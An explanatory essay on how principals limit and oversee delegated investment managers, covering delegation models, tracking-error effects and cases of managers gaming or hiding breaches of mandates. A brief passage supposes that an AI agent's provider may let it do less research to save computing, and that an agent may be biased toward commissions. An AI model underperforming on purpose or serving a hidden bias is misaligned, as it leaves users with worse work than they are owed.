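Trustees can also ask the manager to write down, at the time of each large decision, the reason for it and what would show that it was mistaken. At the next review they can compare the note with what happened. This helps them tell a sensible purchase that turned out badly from a careless one that turned out well. It can fail because an articulate manager can write a persuasive note about almost anything, and trustees who hired the manager for skills they lack may not see the flaw.

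Reviewers find some errors only if they ask the right question. If the cash reserve is in the money-market fund that can suspend withdrawals, it would pass a limit check as cash, and a test withdrawal on a calm day would succeed. A trustee would have to ask whether the charity could withdraw its money during a crash, and the manager would have to read the fund's terms to answer.

### The power to withdraw the mandate

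After a bad review, the trustees can generally end the mandate because they have lost confidence in the manager, as long as they give the notice the contract requires. They don't have to prove a breach or test the manager's results for statistical significance. Replacing the manager is much easier when a separate custodian holds the assets. The trustees tell the custodian to stop accepting the manager's orders, and the assets stay where they are until a new manager takes over.

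The threat of dismissal also supports the rules about limits, because a firm that wants to keep the account has a reason to report its own breaches and pay for them without a dispute. It may also encourage loyalty. The extra fees from the in-house fund come to about $88,000 over seven years, and the risk of having to repay them would not deter a purely self-interested firm. But if the firm makes a profit of $40,000 a year on the endowment and expects to keep it for ten years, dismissal would cost it $400,000. Using the in-house fund would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of dismissal exceeded about 22%. The trustees need much less evidence to become suspicious enough to leave than to win in court.

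This works only if trustees act on what they learn about the manager's conduct. If they dismiss managers mainly for a bad year or two, a careful manager has little more security than a careless one. Dismissal also can't undo what the manager has already done. Even if the trustees fired the firm the day they discovered the in-house fund, $900,000 of the charity's money would stay locked up in it for the rest of the seven years.

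## How tight should the limits be?

The trustees could have kept the $900,000 out of the in-house fund by banning investments they can't sell within a month. But that ban would also stop the manager from buying a good fund of unlisted companies at a fair fee, even though the charity could easily wait longer to sell. Most useful limits prevent some good decisions, so the trustees have to decide how many of those to give up to prevent bad ones.

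Economists call this the problem of optimal delegation, which Bengt Holmström posed in 1977. Alonso and Matouschek solved a general version in *Optimal delegation* (2008). In this version, the agent is better informed than the principal but biased, and the principal can't use payments to correct the bias. The principal can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent chooses the one it prefers.

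### A biased expert and a cap

Suppose the right share allocation for the endowment next year is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%, and only the manager will find out which is right. The manager always prefers an allocation 10 percentage points above the right one, perhaps because a fast-growing fund attracts new clients.

The right allocation is θ, the manager's chosen allocation is a, and the manager's bias is b, here 0.1. The trustees' loss is (a − θ)², so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström proved that the best set of permitted decisions in this setting is an unbroken range. Since this manager is biased only upward, the range needs a cap, c, but no floor.

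The manager chooses θ + b if the cap allows it and c if it doesn't. The expected loss is therefore:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

Raising the cap a little changes the loss at the rate:

dL/dc = b² − (1 − c)²

This is zero at c = 1 − b, and putting that cap back into the formula gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 90%, and the manager reaches it whenever the right allocation is above 80%. In those cases the right allocation averages 90%, so the cap is what the trustees would choose if they knew only that the manager wanted at least that much. When the right allocation is below 80%, the manager always overshoots it by 10 points. The trustees accept this because a lower cap would do more harm in the years when a high allocation was right.

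If the trustees allow no discretion, their best fixed choice is 50%, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12.

| Manager's bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap reduces the loss by only 13% compared with full discretion, while removing all discretion would make the loss almost ten times as large. At a bias of 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than none, but the cap is clearly better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the manager never wants less than 50% in shares, so always chooses the cap. The manager's knowledge then no longer affects the allocation, and the trustees might as well fix it themselves.

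### When the bias or the odds are unknown

The trustees need to know the manager's bias, b, to set the cap, but in practice they have to guess. If they set a 90% cap for a manager whose bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063 instead of 0.054. If they set a 70% cap for a manager whose bias is really 0.1, the loss is 0.015 instead of 0.0087. In both cases the loss is still smaller than with a fixed 50%.

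A cap that the trustees can't enforce is more dangerous. If a manager with a bias of 0.3 evades the cap, for example by using futures that the compliance software doesn't count as shares, the loss is 0.09, which is more than the trustees would have lost by allowing no discretion.

The model also requires the trustees to commit to letting permitted decisions stand. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study principals who can only partly commit to this. They find that when the bias is small, letting the agent choose freely below a threshold is still best for any smooth distribution of circumstances.

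How tight the limits should be depends heavily on the assumption that every allocation is equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has no idea how likely each circumstance is and wants to minimize the worst-case loss. Among fixed limits, full discretion is then optimal for any bias up to 0.5, and no discretion is optimal above that. Intermediate limits no longer help because any fixed rule that lets the agent respond to circumstances exposes the principal to the full bias in at least one of them.

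The principal can do better by drawing the limits at random. In one example with a bias of 0.5, the principal fixes the decision at 0.25 with probability one-third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This reduces the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best rule that He and colleagues find always permits a low default and always forbids a band of decisions just above it. Above that band, it usually allows a range whose ends the principal draws at random. The rule still works if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias.

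Few trustees would sign a mandate with random limits, but the default and the forbidden band are more familiar. A university dean, for example, might let a department offer either a standard salary or, for an exceptional candidate, a much higher one. If the dean also allowed salaries in between, the department could raise every offer a little.

Ball and Gao change a different assumption. Their agent starts out knowing no more than the principal and has to make an effort to learn the right decision. Discretion then has another benefit, because an agent who can't act on research has little reason to do any. When the bias is small, the principal should forbid decisions close to the one that an uninformed agent would choose. In the endowment example, an uninformed manager would choose 60%, which is the average right allocation plus the manager's bias of 10 points. With 60% forbidden, a manager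 who skips the research has to accept a worse guess. This encourages research, but the trustees would be banning an allocation that is sometimes right.

### What limits cost a skilled manager

An investment manager makes hundreds of decisions a year, and limits affect some much more than others. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley published a widely used formula for the combined effect in 2002. It concerns the information ratio, which is average outperformance divided by tracking error:

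IR ≈ TC × IC × √BR

IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and actual outcomes. BR, or breadth, is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a year. TC, the transfer coefficient, measures how closely the portfolio reflects the forecasts. It is 1 if the manager has no constraints and falls towards 0 as limits keep the manager from acting on the forecasts.

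Suppose the endowment's manager has an information coefficient of 0.05, which is like calling 52.5% of coin flips correctly, and makes 100 independent bets a year. Without constraints, the information ratio is 0.05 × √100, or 0.5. At a tracking error of 4%, the manager earns an extra 2% a year, or $400,000. If limits reduce the transfer coefficient to 0.5, the extra return falls to $200,000.

Clarke and his co-authors put the transfer coefficient at 0.3 to 0.8 for many real managers, which in this example would mean an extra $120,000 to $320,000 a year. Institutional Investor's *The cost of constraint*, which covered the study before it was published, reported that common constraints could take several percentage points off returns. A senior executive at a large fund manager called the work brilliant, but fund managers have reason to welcome evidence that they should have more freedom.

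Much of the loss can come from a ban on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. Suppose a company makes up 0.1% of the share index, or $12,000 of the endowment's $12 million in shares. A manager who expects the company to do well can buy up to $1 million of it under the issuer cap, but one who expects it to collapse can only sell the $12,000. The manager can therefore make almost no use of even accurate bad news about small companies.

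This also reduces what the trustees would gain by relaxing the tracking-error limit. As the manager takes bigger positions, the ban on short selling restricts its positions in more companies and the transfer coefficient falls. Doubling the limit from 4% to 8% would therefore less than double the expected gain.

Tight limits also make the manager harder to judge. If they halve the information ratio from 0.5 to 0.25, the trustees need a record of 64 years instead of 16. At a transfer coefficient of 0.5, only a quarter of the variation in the manager's relative results reflects whether the forecasts were right. The manager can forecast well and still have a poor year because of positions the limits imposed.

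The formula is hard to use because nobody can simply count independent bets. A manager who buys 20 banks has made closer to one bet than 20. *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* identifies this as a basic limitation of earlier versions of the formula and proposes a measure that works for realistic portfolios. The formula also takes skill as given. If the IC is zero, the expected outperformance is zero whatever the limits are, so tight limits cost the trustees nothing and may save them some trading costs.

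### How a tracking-error limit can raise total risk

The endowment's manager could use the 4% tracking-error allowance to hold more shares in the hope of beating the benchmark. *Investment strategy performance under tracking error constraints* (Evans and van Vuuren, 2019) describes the economist Richard Roll's 1992 finding that a manager who minimizes tracking error for a given expected outperformance ends up with a beta above 1, which means the portfolio tends to rise and fall by more than the benchmark.

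Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, showed that this kind of optimization always makes the portfolio's total risk higher than the benchmark's. Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management*, give the formulas for the portfolio with the highest expected return at a given tracking error. In simpler notation:

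extra return = S × TE

total variance = σ² + TE² + 2 × TE × R / S

Here σ is the benchmark's standard deviation, and S is the best available ratio of extra return to tracking error. R is the benchmark's expected return minus that of the least risky portfolio.

Suppose the endowment's benchmark has a standard deviation of 10%, S is 0.5 and R is 2%. With a tracking error of 4%, the manager can expect to beat the benchmark by 2% a year. The portfolio's variance is 0.0100 + 0.0016 + 0.0032, or 0.0148, so its standard deviation is about 12.2%. That is more than a fifth higher than the benchmark's, even though the manager has kept to the 4% limit.

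Jorion calls part of the value added in this way illusory, because the client could have earned it by borrowing to buy more of the benchmark. If the benchmark is expected to earn 3% more than cash, borrowing enough to raise risk from 10% to 12.2% would add about 0.65% a year. Roughly a third of the manager's 2% therefore required no skill.

The limit can also discourage diversification. Evans and van Vuuren note that a single company, Naspers, dominates South African share indexes. A manager who holds much less of Naspers than the index does has a more diversified portfolio but a higher tracking error. The safest way to stay within the limit is to keep most of the client's exposure to Naspers.

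Jorion would prefer investors to drop the tracking-error limit and control total risk. Otherwise, he recommends also limiting the portfolio's total volatility, for example to no more than the benchmark's. In the endowment example, if the least risky portfolio has a standard deviation of 5%, the best portfolio that meets both limits still beats the benchmark by about 1.5% a year. The second limit lowers the charity's expected return by about $100,000, but leaves it about $770,000 better off in a bad year, when the return is two standard deviations below average. The second limit looks well worth having, although the figures for a real charity would differ because these formulas allow unlimited short selling.

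Other limits can have similar side effects. *Leverage constraints and asset prices* discusses earlier work suggesting that mutual funds move into riskier assets when they can't borrow as much as they would like. Institutional Investor's *The importance of being unconstrained* criticizes a similar effect of a rule that made Swedish state pension funds keep 30% of their money in low-risk assets. If a fund needs 3.5% above inflation and its safe 30% earns 0.5%, the other 70% has to earn about 4.8%, and the managers may take risks that their organization isn't equipped to handle. A client who tightens one limit should check whether the return target still makes sense.

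### Why narrow mandates persist

*Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) offers an explanation, based on effort, for why investors would use so many limits if limits are this expensive. In its model, a manager works to research one main market and sometimes gets a tip about another without any effort. Acting on the tips would raise the fund's expected return. But good results could then come from a lucky tip, so a bonus for good results would be a weaker incentive to do research, and the employer would have to pay more for the same research.

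If research takes the manager enough effort, or the tips are only modestly useful, the employer is better off confining the manager to the main market. The cheapest contract that does this pays no bonus when the fund rises while the main market falls, which in the model can happen only if the manager invested elsewhere.

A broad mandate also gives the manager access to investments that make a little money in most years and lose a lot in a few. Suppose an investment gains 1% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 30% in the other. It loses 0.55% a year on average, but a manager with a yearly bonus benefits from it 95% of the time and doesn't have to repay the client in the bad year. In the model, deterring managers from choosing such investments is so expensive that only exceptionally talented managers should get broad mandates.

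This is consistent with Ball and Gao's finding that discretion encourages research, because the two models concern different kinds of discretion. Ball and Gao's agent needs the freedom to act on what it learns from research, while He and Xiong's manager can use extra freedom to earn a bonus without doing the research. The endowment's trustees could reasonably give their manager wide discretion over which shares to buy and none over whether to start trading commodities.

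He and Xiong assume that the employer can't base pay on the manager's holdings, since a manager can hide or disguise them. That is too pessimistic for a charity with an independent custodian, and may be too pessimistic for an AI agent if the firm running it keeps a reliable record of every action. Software doesn't get tired, but the effort problem remains because its provider may save money on computing by letting it do less research.

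The evidence on how much limits reduce performance in practice is mixed. He and Xiong cite an estimate that tracking-error constraints weaken the performance of pension funds' trades by about 0.3% a year, which would be $60,000 for the endowment. *Mutual Fund Performance* (Beber, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) compared American funds with benchmarks subject to the same limits as each fund. For a portfolio aiming at an excess return of 8%, restrictions on the size and style of companies added an average of 1.9 percentage points of risk. Rules on cash and borrowing added 1.8 points, restrictions on turnover 1.4 and limits on short selling 0.8. Against the adjusted benchmarks, the funds' average underperformance shrank by 30 to 40%, and the ranking of the best funds changed considerably. The benchmark portfolios were chosen in hindsight, using past returns, so the method may overstate what a manager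 could have earned at the time.

Comparisons between real funds show much smaller effects. Almazan, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?*, studied American share funds from 1994 to 2000 and found similar risk-adjusted returns at funds with many constraints and funds with few. They interpret this as a sign that funds choose the limits that suit their circumstances. If so, a fund that restricts a manager who needs restricting might do as well as one that trusts a manager who deserves it. Both might do worse if they swapped rules, so the similar returns don't mean that limits are harmless.

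Following funds that change their rules is more informative. Clifford, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Restrictions and Fund Performance*, studied mutual funds whose contracts became more like those of hedge funds, which have much more freedom to borrow and sell short. They found no evidence that the changes improved performance, and doubt that the old restrictions had held managers back.

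These results are fairly consistent if most managers have little forecasting skill. Beber and colleagues estimate how much limits cost an ideal portfolio, while Clifford and colleagues observe what actual managers did with more freedom. In the 2002 formula, removing a limit raises the transfer coefficient, but this adds nothing if the IC is zero.

Managers may also leave new freedom unused because they could lose clients by holding an unusual portfolio, even one their written limits allow. *Broken promises, competition, and capital allocation in the mutual fund industry* (Abis and Lines, 2024) found that investors reward funds that outperform peers with similar stated strategies, but withdraw money from funds whose holdings diverge from those of their peers.

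### Knowledge, divergence and other delegates

Managers don't really know the right allocation, as the cap model assumes. A less well-informed manager forms a best estimate, m, and chooses m + b. The trustees' expected loss is then b² plus whatever uncertainty the manager couldn't resolve. If they fix the allocation themselves, they bear all of the uncertainty. Full discretion therefore beats a fixed decision when:

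b² < Var(m)

Var(m) is the part of the trustees' uncertainty that the manager's information resolves. A perfectly informed manager resolves all of it, so in the endowment example Var(m) is 1/12 and the manager should have discretion if their bias is no more than about 0.29. If the manager's information resolves only a quarter of the uncertainty, the threshold falls to about 0.14. A manager with a bias of 0.2 should therefore have discretion in the first case but not the second.

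An agent, whether a person or an AI, should have more discretion the more it knows relative to the principal, and less the more its aims diverge from the principal's. Both the difference in knowledge and the difference in aims can vary between decisions within the same job. An AI agent organizing a 70th birthday can compare the prices of 200 halls in a few minutes, so it should probably have a wide choice of halls, unless its provider earns a commission from some of them. It may have no bias about the guest list, but it knows very little about the family, so the user should decide whom to invite.

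The hardest quantity to estimate for a new AI agent is b. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough should offer every agent the same cap instead of a choice of terms. In the endowment example, the best single cap satisfies:

(1 − c)² = average of b²

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent's bias is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The average of b² is about 0.027, so the best cap is about 83%. Using the average bias of 0.095 would give a cap of about 90%, but squaring gives more weight to the small chance of a badly biased agent. If the trustees review the agent's decisions and become confident that its bias is 0.05, they can raise the cap to 95%. They might want to lower it again when the provider replaces the model, since their evidence was about the old one.

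## How have mandates failed?

A well-chosen cap does little good if the manager can obey it and still defeat its purpose, or if nobody notices when the manager breaks it. Both have happened to large professional clients that had lawyers and consultants. Some agreed to limits that allowed far more risk than they meant to take. Others had managers who picked investments that looked good on the client's measure, or who broke a limit by mistake and then hid it.

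### Unilever against Mercury

In October 2001, the trustees of Unilever's £4 billion pension fund took their former manager, Mercury Asset Management, to the High Court in London, seeking £130 million in damages for negligence. Euromoney's *Fund management*, written during the trial, called the case the first of its kind.

Mercury had managed money for the fund since 1987. Its original instructions were to "maximise long-term returns" at the level of risk normal for a balanced fund. Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the case and later wrote about it in the pensions magazine IPE, called this a "managers know best" approach. After an expensive review, the trustees decided to set the investment policy themselves.

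Their new contract took effect in January 1997 and gave Mercury about £1.09 billion to run. Mercury was to beat a benchmark by 1% a year, measured over at least three years. The contract also said that in normal circumstances the return would not be expected to fall more than 3% below the benchmark over any four successive quarters.

The portfolio returned 9.9% in 1997, against 17.8% for the benchmark, according to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001). In the first quarter of 1998 it returned 9.8%, against 11.2%. The trustees dismissed Mercury that March and put the shortfall over the five quarters at 10.5%. The fund had still grown by about a fifth because share prices were booming, so the trustees were suing over gains the fund had missed.

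Much of the shortfall came from £600 million of British shares run by a young manager, Alistair Lennard. Mondaq's *The Unilever/MAM Case*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith, describes a portfolio of 43 to 63 companies with over 75% of the money in 20 of them. Lennard had bet heavily on general industrial companies, which performed worst of any sector, and held relatively little in financial companies, which performed best. Mercury replaced him in May 1997, but the results got worse.

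The trustees' barrister, Jonathan Sumption, argued that the portfolio's results depended far too much on whether Lennard's opinion of industrial companies was right. The trustees did not sue over the opinion itself.

Lennard replied that the contract allowed what he had done. *Lennard says Unilever contract endorsed him* (Griffiths, 2001) reported his testimony that he could have held as few as 12 companies, with up to 5% in each. He had never held fewer than 37. The 12-company minimum makes sense if the 5% cap applied to the whole account, since British shares made up 60% of the benchmark and 12 × 5% is 60%. An earlier draft, which Unilever's chief investment officer had sent to Mercury, would have raised the cap to 8% and allowed as few as about eight companies.

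### What a 3% tolerance implies

The contract stated a tolerance but no level of risk. The two are connected, because a manager who departs further from the benchmark will fall 3% behind it more often. For normally distributed yearly differences with an average of μ and a tracking error of TE:

Pr(more than 3% behind) = Φ((−3% − μ) / TE)

If Mercury could expect to meet its target, μ is 1% and the formula becomes Φ(−4% / TE).

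| Tracking error | Chance of falling more than 3% behind, if μ = 1% | The same, if μ = 0 | Chance of a year as bad as 1997, if μ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.3% | 6.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4% | 15.9% | 22.7% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 30.9% | 35.4% | 13.3% |

The tolerance therefore sets a risk budget only once the parties agree how often the manager may miss it, and Unilever and Mercury had not agreed. *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* (Klein, 2001) reported that Unilever's lawyers said Mercury should have been 95% certain of staying within 3%. By the formula, that allows a tracking error of about 2.4%. Peter Stanyer, Mercury's head of risk control, said the firm had followed the industry standard of one miss in six years, which allows about 4.1%. The same sentence in the contract could support either budget, though one is 70% larger than the other.

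Stanyer conceded that Mercury had assumed its managers would beat the benchmark by 1% a year, and that the chance of a miss was 50% higher if they only matched it. Both concessions hurt his side. The formula gives a similar increase, from 12.7% to 19.6%, at a tracking error of 3.5%, which is roughly where Tapley says Mercury started.

Mercury had also calculated its risk over calendar years, while the contract measured performance over any four successive quarters. Three years contain three calendar years but nine runs of four successive quarters, so Mercury had more chances to miss than it had assumed.

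The risk-measurement software also had a weakness. It estimated tracking error from monthly figures and multiplied by √12 to get a yearly one, which is correct only if monthly results are uncorrelated. Mercury's fund lagged for eight quarters in a row, from the second quarter of 1996. If the correlation between successive months is 0.2 and fades as the months get further apart, the true yearly figure is about 20% higher than the software's. Just Food reported that Stanyer admitted he had once told colleagues the tool was "to a degree, built on sand".

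The cap on individual companies was far too loose to keep the account within the tolerance. Suppose each company's share price movements, excluding those shared with the market, have a standard deviation of 25% a year and are independent of other companies'. Twelve equal holdings would give the British shares a tracking error of about 25% ÷ √12, or 7.2%. Even if everything else matched the benchmark, the whole account's tracking error would be 60% of that, or 4.3%. A manager could therefore obey the cap and still exceed even Mercury's own risk budget.

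### Who was at fault?

The manager had a fair case on the wording. Merrill Lynch, which had bought Mercury in 1997, argued that the targets were not binding and that the 3% tolerance never appeared in the minutes of trustee meetings. PLANSPONSOR reported that the judge called a target under this agreement "a pretty nebulous" concept. The trustees knew that Mercury liked to hold few companies. Their target was also demanding, since beating the benchmark by 1% with a tracking error of 2.4% requires an information ratio of about 0.4.

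Unilever had also reviewed its manager poorly. Its chief investment officer, Wendy Mayall, received a detailed report on Mercury's bad results in 1996, before the new contract began. Griffiths (2001), in *Unilever fund chief 'ignored warnings'*, reported that she had not read all of it and told the court it "went on file somewhere."

But the trustees had hired Mercury for its expertise, and the contract required "the highest standards of care and expertise". A 5% cap on each company doesn't require the manager to reach it. Mercury's risk staff were much better placed than the trustees to see that the cap and the tolerance didn't fit together, and could have asked in 1996 how often the trustees would accept a miss. The trustees seem to have had the better argument about the mandate's purpose, though it is harder to say whether Mercury was legally negligent.

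The case settled in December 2001, after 28 days, so no court answered the question. Press reports put the payment at about £70 million, just over half the claim. Merrill Lynch admitted no liability. Its spokesman called the contract "unique", but a London fund manager had told Euromoney that terms of plus 1% and minus 3% were quite standard. No wave of similar claims followed. According to the law firm CMS, the only other pension fund reported to have recovered money was that of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which also settled with Mercury. CMS notes that a claimant has to prove that a competent manager would not have done so badly, and reconstructing years of investment decisions is expensive.

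The mandate failed mainly because its limits permitted a portfolio that the tolerance was meant to rule out. In his review of British institutional investment that same year, Paul Myners had recommended that trustees and managers agree a written objective, benchmark and risk parameters that fit the fund's overall aims, along with the manager's approach and the period for judging it. The government adopted this as best practice. For Unilever, it might have been enough to add one sentence setting a maximum tracking error or the number of years in 20 in which the manager could miss.

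### Buying the riskiest bond in the class

Unilever's trustees could at least see the shortfall in their returns. Extra risk is harder to see when the client measures risk by rating or category, because a manager can choose the riskiest investment that still qualifies.

In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, Becker and Ivashina (2013) studied this among American insurance companies. An insurer invests its own assets rather than a client's, but regulators restrict its risk much as a mandate would. At the time of the study, regulators sorted corporate bonds into six classes by credit rating and required insurers to hold more capital against bonds in the riskier classes.

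Insurers preferred highly rated bonds, which the rule was meant to encourage. But among bonds with the same rating, they systematically chose those that had higher yields and cost more to insure against default, both signs that investors considered them riskier. Suppose two bonds have the same rating, but one yields 5% and the other 5.6%. An insurer that invests $100 million in the second bond earns $600,000 a year more than it would from the first, and needs no more capital to hold it.

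The bonds that insurers bought did not perform better afterwards, though they were more volatile and more exposed to general market falls. The behavior was strongest in economic booms, at poorly governed insurers, and at those for which the capital requirement was the tightest constraint. According to a 2016 summary by CFA Institute, the insurers that did it most had the largest falls in share price during the financial crisis. The summary attributes the problem to slow credit ratings, since a bond's price can reflect trouble well before its rating does.

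The rule also affected how much companies borrowed. When insurers were reaching for yield, firms whose bonds had high yields for their BBB rating issued more debt than other BBB-rated firms. A widely used limit can therefore increase the supply of the investments used to exploit it.

In this case, the measure of risk failed. In 2021 American regulators replaced the six risk classes for bonds with narrower ones, so the safest and riskiest bonds in a class now differ less in risk. This change doesn't help when a bond's rating is too generous. A client who writes "investment grade only" into a mandate has the same problem. The client could also limit how far the portfolio's average yield may exceed that of government bonds, which would be harder to game because it uses market prices.

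### When the manager supplies the label

A bond fund's manager may also report the facts that determine its label. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compared the credit quality that American bond funds reported with the bonds in their published holdings. Up to 31.4% of the funds held riskier bonds than they reported, which put them in a safer category than they belonged in.

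These funds seemed to outperform the others in their category, because riskier bonds usually pay more. Morningstar, which used the funds' own summaries to classify them, gave them more stars, and investors put more money into them. In a 2019 working paper, Chen and colleagues found that the funds' performance was mediocre once they were placed in the right category. The funds also did significantly worse than their supposed peers when junk bonds crashed. Misreporting was more common after several quarters of heavy losses, when managers had the most to gain from looking better.

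Retirement Income Journal's *Performance-Enhanced Bond Funds* notes that Morningstar published a response to the findings, and 31.4% is the study's highest figure. Still, the comparison needed no secret information, because the funds had disclosed their holdings. A rating system relied on a summary instead. The report failed, and the obvious fix is for the client, or someone independent of the manager, to work out the category from the holdings.

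### Imitating skill

Unskilled managers can still fool a client who ignores labels and pays only for results. Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that no fee contract based only on returns can attract skilled managers while keeping out unskilled ones who imitate them.

Suppose a manager with no skill wants to beat the benchmark by 4% a year. The manager buys the benchmark portfolio and also sells insurance against some rare event, such as a market crash, with the whole fund as security. If the event has probability q each year, wipes out the fund when it happens, and the insurance sells at a fair price, then a surviving fund grows by an extra factor of 1/(1 − q):

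1 / (1 − q) = 1.04, so q ≈ 3.8%

The fund is ruined about one year in 26. In all other years it beats the benchmark by exactly 4%, so its measured tracking error is zero. The chance of a perfect five-year record is 1/1.04⁵, or about 82%. Even over the 16 years it takes to distinguish a good manager from a lucky one, the imitator has a 53% chance of a perfect record, a higher chance than an honest, skilled manager would have.

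If the charity with the $20 million endowment paid this manager 20% of any outperformance, the fee would be $160,000 in the first year. The charity's expected return would match the benchmark's before fees and fall below it after fees, and the charity would risk losing everything.

Some obvious changes to the contract don't work. If the charity holds back the bonuses for five years, the imitator still collects them 82% of the time. A large enough penalty for losses would deter the imitator, but it would also deter skilled managers, who sometimes lose money too. Foster and Young conclude that delayed bonuses and repayment clauses can't stop the gaming unless clients can also see the manager's positions and strategy. The returns wouldn't reveal the trick before the crash, but the endowment's ban on borrowing would catch it if the ban covered derivatives and the custodian reported every contract.

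### AXA Rosenberg's missing risk control

Clients also depend on the manager's systems to apply the mandate correctly, and on its staff to admit when those systems fail. AXA Rosenberg, an American firm, chose shares with a computer model, largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), one part of the model estimated how much each company would earn for investors and another estimated risk. A third part, the optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio for each client's benchmark.

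In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. Some of its components sent figures to the optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, and the two programmers who linked them failed to convert the decimals. A 5% risk sent as 0.05 would look a hundred times smaller than one sent as 5, so the optimizer gave almost no weight to risks that many companies share, such as a downturn in one industry. The firm ran simulations before the launch, but nobody independently checked the programmers' code.

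Clients complained that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. An employee found the cause in June 2009 while testing a replacement model, and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about the problem to keep quiet and wait for the new model. According to a second SEC order, against Rosenberg himself, he told a director that October that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Meanwhile, the firm blamed market volatility for the poor results.

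The chief executive learned of the error in November 2009 from an employee who felt compelled to tell him, after the firm had already corrected it. Clients learned of it in April 2010, almost ten months after it was first discovered and two weeks after SEC examiners had arrived at the firm's offices. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost them about $217 million, an average of about $357,000 each.

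The firm's risk measurement failed first, and then its reporting. Its policy already required any control failure costing more than $25,000 to be reported to a senior executive, and the actual loss was over 8,000 times that. The policy didn't work because the person who wanted to hide the error had more authority than the people who knew about it. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted colleagues had full access to the code, and none of them worked in compliance.

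AXA Rosenberg repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* (2012) called these cases the first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The settlement also required the firm to bring its research center under the same controls as the rest of the business, set up an anonymous reporting line, and hire an independent consultant experienced with quantitative models to review how it documented and disclosed coding errors. The anonymous line is probably the most useful of these measures, since at least one employee had wanted to speak up from the start.

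### Western Asset's reclassified bond

Western Asset Management, another American firm, had a correct limit in its software and removed it by changing one field. On January 31, 2007, the firm began buying a privately sold security whose documents barred employee benefit plans covered by the federal law ERISA from owning it. *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser*, an account by the law firm Goodwin on JD Supra, describes the events that followed.

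Western Asset's compliance system first listed the security as asset-backed, a type it blocked for ERISA clients. The next day, a compliance officer following up an overnight alert had the type changed to "corporate debt", which the system automatically permitted for those clients. Compliance staff had relied on outside data services and the firm's own traders to classify the security, and hadn't read the offering documents. The firm eventually bought more than $90 million of the security for 99 ERISA accounts.

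The SEC (2014) called this a coding error, while the US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M* says that the firm's system recognized the ban and the firm overrode it. Both descriptions fit the events but suggest different fixes. If the officer misunderstood the security, the firm needed someone to read the documents. If staff could lift a ban to clear an alert, the firm also needed a second person to approve any change that would allow a forbidden investment.

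A former client pointed out the problem in October 2008. Western Asset's policy required it to correct errors immediately and reimburse any loss. But its compliance committee searched the clients' guidelines for key words, missed a relevant rule covering two accounts, and decided that no "error" had occurred under the policy. The firm sold the securities in May and June 2009 for much less than it had paid, and told the clients about the problem in August 2010.

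The limit failed, and then the review failed because the people deciding whether the firm owed its clients money worked for the firm. The SEC criticized the narrow definition of "error". Western Asset agreed to distribute about $10 million to the affected clients, pay $1 million each to the SEC and the Labor Department, and hire a compliance consultant. A contract could prevent the same dispute by defining an error as any purchase the account wasn't allowed to make, whatever the cause, and by requiring the firm to notify the client within a few days of discovering one.

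The firm's controls remained weak after the settlement. In June 2026 Western Asset agreed to pay a $100 million penalty over trades between 2021 and 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026) describes how a co-chief investment officer placed orders by telephone and often waited until the day's settlement prices were known before deciding which clients would get them. According to the SEC, he gave winning trades to favored portfolios and losing ones to others. Operations and compliance staff knew that he allocated trades late, but the firm did not take reasonable steps to check whether he allocated them fairly. Software could have blocked any order that did not specify the client accounts in advance.

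### Allianz's altered risk reports

In the largest of these losses, the reports looked normal. Allianz Global Investors, part of the German insurer Allianz, sold an options strategy called Structured Alpha to about 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. The institutions invested about $11 billion and paid over $550 million in fees.

The strategy could lose a great deal in a crash, and its managers hid this from clients by altering figures. The SEC (2022) gives two examples. In one risk report, somebody changed the loss expected in a market crash from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting the 2. In another case, a daily loss of 18.26% became 9.26%. When markets fell in March 2020, investors in the strategy lost more than $5 billion.

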